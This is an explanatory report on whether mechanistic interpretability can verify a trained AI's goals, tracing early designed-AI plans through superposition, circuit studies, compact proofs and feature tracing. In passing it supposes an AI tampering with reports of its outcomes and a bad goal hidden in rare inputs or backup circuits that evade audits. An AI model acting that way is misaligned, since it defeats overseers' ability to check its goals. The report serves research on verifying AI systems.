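# Whether mechanistic interpretability can verify an AI system's goals as plans for designed AI assumed

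## What plans for designed AI expected to be able to check

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. A network's behaviour is not written line by line but comes from an automatic training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Researchers try to recover from those numbers an account that a person can follow. Safety is one of their main reasons, because people who could read an AI system's goals would not have to guess them from how it behaves while they are watching.

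People wanted to read an AI's goals before mechanistic interpretability was a field. Between about 2000 and 2015, a small group of writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, made plans for a kind of AI that nobody had built. This report calls it "designed AI" because in the plans its builders write or specify its goal system and reasoning themselves. Its "goals", or "values", are whatever it pursues across situations, including untested ones. The planners expected the builders to be able to inspect and check those goals. Today's leading AI systems are trained networks whose goals nobody wrote down, and it is an open question whether people can use interpretability to check those goals as they were supposed to be able to with designed AI.

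### Why testing behaviour would not be enough

The plans were pessimistic about control. In the design document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought it prudent to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an advanced AI. He also ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since they might work for a while but would fail in the long run. Safety would therefore depend almost entirely on the AI's own motivation.

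He distinguished a motivation from a list of actions. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road people should drive on. Both want fewer traffic accidents but disagree about which rule would achieve that. A "Friendly" traffic controller (his word for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them) would send cars to whichever side in fact minimises accidents. Someone who only watches the controller send cars to the right can't tell whether it wants fewer accidents or simply prefers the right-hand side. The two motivations would produce different behaviour only if the facts changed and the left became safer, and by then a controller that simply prefers the right may cause accidents.

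Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, reached the same conclusion through engineering examples. A toaster's designer pictures bread and how it reacts to heat, but not cloth, which may catch fire in the toaster. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, was different. Its programmers could not have entered a good move for every position, and if they had, the program would have played no better than they did. They gave up predicting its individual moves but had justified confidence that those moves would tend to steer the game towards a win.

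A general AI would put its builders in that position across thousands of contexts, some of which no human has yet encountered. Because the builders would have no list of safe actions to test it against, the two authors concluded that "we must verify what the system is trying to do", rather than verify that it behaves safely in every setting. They conceded that this sounds like an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. Still, they found it hard to see what other guarantee could exist for a general intelligence working on unforeseen problems.

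Yudkowsky specified more exactly what the guarantee covers in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post from late 2008. He hoped for an AI that would rewrite itself perhaps a billion times in sequence without ever losing a guarantee about its values. The guarantee covers the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, but not the consequences of those actions in the outside world.

### How the builders were to know

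The planners expected to know an AI's goals from its design. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) opens by describing an ideal, before considering any trade-offs. Perfect software, he wrote, can be "definitely known by the system designers to be perfectly reliable", for reasons they can easily explain to people who do not program. He added in a footnote that anyone working on a real system should stay professionally paranoid. A later summary of the document on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives a more concrete requirement. Once an AI has any real general intelligence, its "shaper network" (roughly, the part of the goal system that determines which values the AI adopts) must have "fully understood content".

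Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) argues that design should make it possible to know an AI's goals. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program even multiplies, which follows from the halting problem, a classic result about the limits of computation. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they can understand. The chapter's model for checking an AI is the way engineers prove a chip correct. A human picks the intermediate steps, a theorem-proving program fills in the formal detail, and a simple checker verifies every line, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might check changes to its own code in a similar way and so keep its goals knowably stable, though he did not work the idea out.

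Neural networks did badly by this standard. In the chapter, Yudkowsky called them opaque because the user has no idea how the network reaches its decisions, and he said they could not easily be made transparent afterwards. He worried that the field would end up with mature, powerful techniques that researchers could not use for a Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave the example of a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet approvals of black applicants keep falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible,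 but if it is a decision tree, a branching series of explicit questions, an auditor may be able to discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or once lived in very poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted AI algorithms to be both powerful and "transparent to inspection".

In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, described one common view, though he doubted that anyone could identify a consensus. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence, and being able to inspect it from inside allows further kinds of check. Logic-based AI was considered the most transparent, because its builders write its knowledge and rules of reasoning as statements in a formal language, whose axioms fix what each statement means. Some such systems also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a formal specification.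 Engineers had already applied it to flight control software, pacemakers, compilers and the cores of operating systems. But Muehlhauser acknowledged that the methods people found most useful tended to be the least transparent.

None of these authors claimed to be able to check an AI's goals yet. In a paper drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted the creation of AI to become "the exact application of an exact art", but he also described the field as too chaotic for money alone to help. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned that a verdict of "safe" is useful only if the procedure behind it would not give the same verdict for an unsafe system, and they noted that AI research had a record of purely hopeful expectations. They suggested that AI built on probability theory would lend itself better to predictable goals than evolved programs would, but they called this suggestion controversial.

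Muehlhauser's caveats are more serious because they apply to the methods that were supposed to be transparent. He quoted computer scientist John Fox's 1993 warning that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use, and that nobody can exhaustively monitor the surroundings in which a real system operates. He noted that in one of the best-known industrial uses of formal methods, engineers had applied them to about a tenth of the system. He also noted that a logical system of 200 rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic network of 200 nodes, but that it is much less clear how 100,000 rules compare with 100,000 nodes. MIRI left that question open, as well as how much transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the interface people use to inspect it.

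### Four demands

Verification, in the sense these plans need, means establishing what a system's goals are, and that nothing else drives it, on every input that matters. That is more than asking for a readable program, and it helps to split it up:

1. Find where the goal is represented.
2. Read its content.
3. Show that it drives behaviour on all relevant inputs.
4. Show that nothing else does.

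The traffic controller's builders meet demand 1 by pointing to the part of the program that ranks one outcome above another. Demand 2 requires them to identify what it ranks outcomes by. This might be accidents or *reported* accidents, and a clever controller could reduce reported accidents by interfering with the reports. For demand 3, they have to show that this ranking still decides what the controller does in fog, during an evacuation, and after the city has tripled in size. Demand 4 fails if a forgotten rule elsewhere in the program also directs cars, however good the ranking is.

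A careful look at the right part of the system could be enough to find and read the goal. The last two demands are a harder kind of problem because they are claims about every relevant input and every other part of the system. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but passing tests proves it only if the tests cover every case. This is why the planners kept seeking proofs. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he complains that programs produced by simulated evolution mostly do what one asks under the circumstances one has tested, and may do something else as well.

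The builders of a designed AI would have met demand 1 with almost no extra work, because they would have put the goal there themselves. They would have met demand 2 to the extent that they had written the goal in a language with exact meanings. They would have relied on understanding the whole design, and on formal proof where possible, to meet demands 3 and 4.

### What a trained network is made of

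The builders of a trained network do not have this advantage. A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode a sentence, and the output might give a probability for each possible next word. The calculation runs through layers. In a simple layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

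Once training is over, the weights stay the same for every input. The numbers that the layers compute, called activations, differ with each input. Training sets the weights without anyone deciding what a given weight is for. It starts from random weights. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

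Anyone who has a trained network's file can look up every weight and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But these numbers alone don't explain the network's behavior. MIRI's post quotes an engineer's remark from 1999 that developers can learn little about why a network produced a certain result by inspecting its weights.

Interpretability researchers need larger units than single numbers. The most important is the feature, a property of the input or of the network's own state that the network represents. One feature could be "this text is in French". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space. If a layer has 4,000 neurons, its activations at any moment are a list of 4,000 numbers, which one can treat as an arrow in a 4,000-dimensional space. The further that arrow extends along the "French" direction, the more strongly the feature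 is present.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as detecting a repeated name in a sentence. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation. They remove a component's activity, or replace it with its average or its activity on another input, and see how the output changes. If the output changes as the explanation predicts, the component mattered for that input. If nothing changes, the explanation may be wrong, or another component may be performing the same computation.

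The individual neuron is a natural place to look for features. Muehlhauser noted in a footnote to his 2013 post that one can get a sense of what a network has learned by asking which inputs would activate a particular node most. This works well when those inputs are all of one kind, but often they aren't. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic, and an observer cannot tell from its activation alone which of them the network has detected.

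### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic neurons, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that very small networks do this under certain conditions.

In the simplest demonstration, each input is a list of five numbers, one for each feature. A number is 0 if its feature is absent and a random strength between 0 and 1 if it is present. The network compresses the five numbers into two, then reconstructs all five from those two. The two stored numbers are h = Wx, where x is the input and W is a table of weights with two rows and five columns. The reconstruction is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of five adjustable constants. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, with errors on some features counting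 more than errors on others. Each column of W can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, showing where the network has put that feature.

The drawing depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how often each one is absent. When all five are present in every input, the network gives the two most important features a direction each, at right angles, and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four of them in two pairs, and the arrows in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and the arrows form a pentagon.

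The arrows of a regular pentagon stand 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere with one another. If every arrow has length 1 and only one feature is on, at full strength, that feature reads 1. Its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) even though they are off, and the two features further away read −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A negative constant in b can cancel the 0.31, and slightly longer arrows make up for what the constant takes from the true reading, so the reconstruction is about right.

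When two features that are not neighbours are switched on, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The two active features barely register, and the inactive one wrongly appears to be present. When all five features are on at equal strength, the arrows cancel and both stored numbers are zero, so all information about the input is lost.

Sparsity makes the overlap tolerable by making these collisions rare. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 8% of inputs. This rises to about 26% if each is present 20% of the time, and to 100% if all are always present. At 10%, the pentagon causes real errors on about one input in twelve, but it lets the network represent three features that it would otherwise have had to drop. Large networks have much more room for this because they have thousands of dimensions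 rather than the toy's two, and the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The pentagon also shows how a polysemantic neuron could arise. If the two stored numbers are the activations of two units, each unit responds to at least four of the five features, however the pentagon is rotated, so neither unit has a meaning of its own. All five features are present as directions, but a search that examines one unit at a time will not find them.

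Researchers dispute how far this applies to large networks. Superposition is still a hypothesis about them. Some researchers have based an argument about safety on the hypothesis, while a 2026 claim that most neurons are readable after all challenges it. Elhage and colleagues also knew the toy model's five features because they had invented them, but nobody has such a list for a trained language model.

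## Small networks decoded completely, and the cost of turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers have come closest to the knowledge that designed AI was supposed to offer by studying very small networks trained on arithmetic. These networks have no goals in any interesting sense, but each uses a method that nobody wrote down, and the task is so well defined that anyone can check a proposed explanation of it. If interpretability failed on these networks, there would be little reason to expect it to recover goals from a far larger system.

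### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do this on a clock with 113 hours. A transformer turns each item of input, or token, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads then move information between tokens, neurons process the result, and the network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. This transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right.

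Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotation. It first places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for frequency k, and the embedding stores the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding 113 to a number moves it exactly k full turns around the circle, so numbers that differ by 113 land on the same point, as modular addition requires. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which lands on the same point as 37, the correct answer modulo 113.

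The attention heads and neurons then combine the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The results are the coordinates of a + b on the circle. To read off the answer, the network scores every candidate c with a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so the network can store them in its output weights, and this step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

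A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, just short of a full turn of 113. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by eight gets about 1.4.

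Nanda and colleagues tested this account against the weights, the activations and the effects of ablation. The table of weights from the neurons to the logits reduces almost entirely to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons mostly follow a simple formula in a single frequency, and the third identity, summed over the five frequencies, accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. This is good evidence that the unexplained remainder was not helping the network's performance.

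The network got all its training examples right early on but did badly on unseen pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy jumped. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". The decoding let Nanda and colleagues track the five frequencies and see the circuit forming gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while the score on unseen pairs stayed flat.

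They say in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. This is slightly too strong, even though their work is the field's standard example of complete understanding. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they showed the neurons' output fits the trigonometric formulas but did not explain how a layer of ReLUs produces it. The later paper sets out to explain that step, with a formal proof.

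We can check that the network adds correctly without an explanation of how it works, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs and a computer can try them all in moments. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible 1,000-token prompts. A machine that had tried a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10^36 of them. Verification has to rely on an explanation only where testing every input is impossible, as it is for a language model.

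### The same sums by other methods

The explanation also turned out not to apply to every network trained on this kind of task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method just described, which the researchers called the Clock. Others also put the numbers on a circle but then used a different method, called the Pizza.

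A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. With a little trigonometry, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second bracket depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network computes which line the midpoint is on, like finding which slice of a pizza an olive is on. The factor in front depends only on the difference between the two numbers. When the numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, this factor is close to zero and the midpoint falls near the centre, where the lines meet and are hard to distinguish. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4% with three.

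Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart because only the Pizza's logits carry that extra factor. For single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. This is a little worrying, because researchers who had thought only of the Clock might have put the unexplained quarter down to noise.

Which method a network learns depends on details of its design. The Clock must multiply its two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks switched later.

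Many networks did neither. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34.31% arranged the numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was about 6% to 12%. Zhong and colleagues found lines and more complicated curves in some of the rest, but left analyzing them for later. Other researchers have since looked for a more abstract description covering the different circuits, as in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

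The variety is harmless for addition, because all these networks answer every possible question correctly. It would matter for a system like Yudkowsky's traffic controller, whose behaviour does not reveal its goal. An auditor who has decoded one such system can't assume that the next one, trained on the same data, works the same way.

Earlier analyses found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of measuring tool. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of one fixed number, so one can multiply two of them by adding their exponents. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network's embeddings again use only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to be doing addition on a circle. This offers some encouragement,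 because a network that looks unreadable may only need a better choice of coordinates. But mathematicians knew which coordinates to try for multiplication, and nobody knows nearly as much about how a language model might represent its values.

### What an explanation saves

Under the plans for designed AI, formal proof would cover the cases that tests can't reach. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a trained network makes such a proof shorter.

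They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no layer of neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, so the largest gets most of the attention, and the network then copies what it attends to into its answer.

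The researchers wanted a guaranteed lower bound, a percentage that the network's true accuracy cannot fall below. Each proof combines a program that calculates the bound from the weights with a mathematical argument that the program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. The argument is short, so a proof's length is roughly the amount of calculation. At one extreme, a proof can run the network on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) inputs and get the exact accuracy. At the other, it can calculate nothing and conclude only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

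An explanation of how a network works can reduce the number of cases a proof must check. The order of the four numbers hardly affects these networks, and attention only takes a weighted average of what it reads. Gross and colleagues used these facts to show that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the network is right on all such sequences built from a given input, it is also right on that input. The computation then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fifth power, so they called this the cubic proof. "Sub-cubic" proofs reduce the computation further by assuming that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

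A valid proof can't simply ignore what the explanation leaves out. It has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network do as much damage as they possibly could. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and these are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
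| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for adding uneven terms | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude estimate of one error term | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces computation by only another factor of 16, and its bound is a further 25 points lower. The networks are the same in every row, so the lower bounds reflect what the provers could not account for with less computation, rather than worse performance by the networks. For proofs of a given length, the bounds were also tighter for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely.

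### Why small errors spoil the bound

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "structureless noise". The table that determines how much attention each number gets is the product of four smaller tables of weights. In that product, one direction (the number's size) is about 620 times stronger than the next, so a proof can safely treat the rest as a small error. But multiplying the tables out takes a lot of computation. A proof that needed less would simplify each of the four tables separately, and each simplification leaves a small remainder with no pattern that anyone can describe.

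In the real network these remainders mostly cancel, but the prover can't explain why and so must assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error estimate was orders of magnitude too large, which made the bound useless. To illustrate, if 10,000 independent errors each have size 1 and a random sign, their total will typically be about 100, but it could be 10,000. A proof has to use the larger figure unless someone can show that the errors cancel.

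With more layers, the errors could build up further. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why noise doesn't compound in neural networks. If they are right, a better explanation would not fix the proof. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for heuristic arguments about the typical case.

A proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could check one by one. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training the language model GPT-3 took, while the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. The computation the proof needs grows roughly as v³k², where v is the size of the vocabulary and k is the length of the input. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 10^21 operations, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3's training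 took. A proof covering all 10^5000 possible prompts could therefore be feasible if the network does something as simple as finding a maximum and somebody has understood it well. Nobody has a comparable explanation of a whole language model, and Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach can scale.

These proofs would have two problems even with a good explanation. First, they bound average accuracy over random inputs, so with a guarantee of 95.3%, the network could still be wrong on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. This may be tolerable in a network that compares numbers, but an AI with a bad goal might act on it only in rare circumstances, which could all fall within the share of inputs where the guarantee allows errors. Second, the method requires a formal specification of good performance. This is easy to write for "outputs the largest number", but nobody knows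 how to write it for "has no wish to deceive its users".

Compact proofs are already useful for grading explanations, though. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) takes competing explanations of networks trained to combine symmetries, turns each into a proof, and compares the proofs by length and by the tightness of their bounds. These criteria are less subjective than whether an explanation sounds plausible, and the paper's own explanation yields shorter proofs with tighter bounds. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build such a proof from a learned dictionary of features. Part of the error then comes from several features acting on the same neuron, which the superposition hypothesis suggests would be common in large networks.

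### Turning a network back into code

A more direct approach is to replace the network with a program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that does this automatically for recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state (their working memory) from step to step.

MIPS searches for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly and then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. If the network's hidden states form tight clusters or a regular grid as it runs, MIPS treats them as bits or whole numbers. It can then write the network's operation as a lookup table, search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table, and put those formulas into a Python program.

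In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into just four clusters. The clusters corresponded to two bits, the digit to output and the digit to carry, and MIPS had recovered the textbook "ripple-carry" method. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a program-verification tool, to prove that the extracted code correctly adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the test set. This is very close to what the planners of designed AI had in mind, since a person can read every line and a machine has checked that the code works. The proof covers the program and not the network, but anyone who wants the guarantee can run the program instead.

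MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that had to write a program from examples, solved 30. MIPS achieved its 52% success rate under favourable conditions, because the tasks were all simple list operations and Michaud and colleagues had already dropped any that their networks failed to learn perfectly. MIPS could extract a program for running addition modulo 3, but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. Some networks were too noisy for it to recover the right whole numbers. Others, such as those that found the most common digit in a list, stored information as continuous quantities, whereas MIPS looks for discrete states.

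Code is not always readable either. For a network that added the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without its simplification step produced a program full of lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190", which a reader would struggle to recognise as a sum. With that step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

### Proofs about stand-ins for language models

Nobody has extracted a program like this from a language model. Researchers often study a stand-in instead, such as a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. How much it reveals about the model depends on how closely it matches the model.

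*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses formal verification to prove upper limits on the difference between a model's layer and its stand-in. For a given sentence, Ladner and Althoff collect the activations that arise at a layer when synonyms replace the sentence's words, and take the smallest convex shape that contains them. A verifier then proves that the outputs of the layer and its stand-in differ by at most δ in every coordinate, at every point in the shape. This is stronger than a test because the shape contains infinitely many points. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that interpretability is impossible or computationally hard.

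However, the guarantee depends on the shape, which Ladner and Althoff build from sampled activations because their verifier can't yet propagate a whole set of inputs through the full model. The guarantee therefore covers one layer at a time, near particular sentences, and an activation outside the shape could behave differently.

Within those limits, the results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, are discouraging. The gap between model and stand-in grows in later layers, so much that the authors doubt that the features can be meaningfully interpreted. The largest differences they found by deliberate search also grow, so the verifier's caution is not the only cause. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proven limit by about 90%. But of the 20 features most active on the original sentence, the verifier could guarantee only two or three a place in the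 top 20 when synonyms replaced the sentence's words.

Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym. Ladner and Althoff hope to chain the guarantees for individual layers into one for a whole model, but the sets they can handle are still too small, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's sixth layer. They also point out that a faithful stand-in can still be incomplete. If its dictionary has no entry for an unsafe feature, an auditor who reads the dictionary won't find that feature.

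## Circuits traced in language models

Unlike a network that only adds numbers, a language model uses the same weights for many tasks, such as completing recipes, legal arguments and computer code. Researchers therefore usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for the circuit that produces it.

### A circuit for choosing a name

The standard early example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object, as most people would. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

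It would be enough to list the names so far, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit they found does roughly this, with three main classes of heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first one and signal that the name has come up before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction.

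Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. They applied the replacement only along the path they were testing, such as the direct route from that head to the model's output, and held other heads' outputs fixed. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" dropped, that path had carried information about the names.

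The researchers first identified the name movers, three heads near the end of the network. When they simulated one of these heads attending to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The procedure that had found these heads was then used to identify four heads that influence where they attend, and after that the heads that feed those four.

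The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, the researchers replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, measured by the difference between the two names' logits. But the researchers left all the neuron layers running. GPT-2 can't do the task if all the neuron layers after the first are removed, so an essential part of the computation remained unexplained.

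Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should lead it to choose the wrong name. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, and that some heads responded to the second "Mary" in ways their analysis did not cover.

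### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues also switched off all the name movers at once. To their surprise, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the job. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

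Self-repair makes ablation much harder to interpret, because a component that seems irrelevant may have a backup. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits that gives the right answer if either one works. Ablating one has no effect, and an explanation that includes only one reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

They therefore added a stricter test, called completeness, which requires that removing any subset of the circuit's heads harm the performance of the circuit and the whole model equally. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so they tested a sample. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging subset, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 87% of the model's original preference.

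The share of behaviour recovered would not have revealed this. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within about 3% of the full model's score, while the circuit that included them missed it by about 13%, even though the simpler circuit was easier to prove incomplete. So if an auditor ablated a component that seemed to hold an unwanted goal and saw no change, that would not show that the goal had no influence.

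### The same search in a model 600 times larger

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2 small's 117 million. They studied only the last step of answering multiple-choice questions, when the model has identified the right answer and must find the letter that goes with it. A 7-billion-parameter version of the model scored only 26% when it had to give the letter, which is about chance, while the large model scored 68%.

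The methods for locating components still worked. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and neuron layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activity of all 45 from one question into another, the model usually gave the first question's letter.

The "correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it. To learn how a head finds that label, Lieberum and colleagues compressed the signals it uses to three dimensions. This didn't hurt its performance on normal questions, which suggested that the head was tracking something simple, like "third item in the list".

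The heads apparently use both position in the list and something specific to the usual labels A, B, C and D. When the researchers replaced those labels with random capital letters, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

Lieberum and colleagues summarised a head in a few lines of pseudocode but warned that its variable names were only approximately right. They thought the missing details would matter for odd inputs, such as a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D. An explanation that works on ordinary questions but fails on odd ones is of limited use for verification. The researchers also suspected that self-repair by backup components had distorted some confusing results from patching one component at a time.

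### From heads to features

Part of the difficulty may be that attention heads are the wrong unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, points out that heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic. Researchers at Anthropic have instead traced circuits made of features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. The method produces an "attribution graph", a diagram of the steps that led the model to a particular output.

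The researchers first build a replacement model by training a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder learns to imitate the model's neuron layers using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. People label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

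The replacement is only a rough copy. The best one for a small 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which the researchers selected to exclude the easiest predictions. So they make two corrections for each prompt they study. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

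With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a × w, where a is the earlier feature's activation and w is the weight of the connection between them. All the effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so one can divide the credit for its activity exactly among its causes, including any error nodes.

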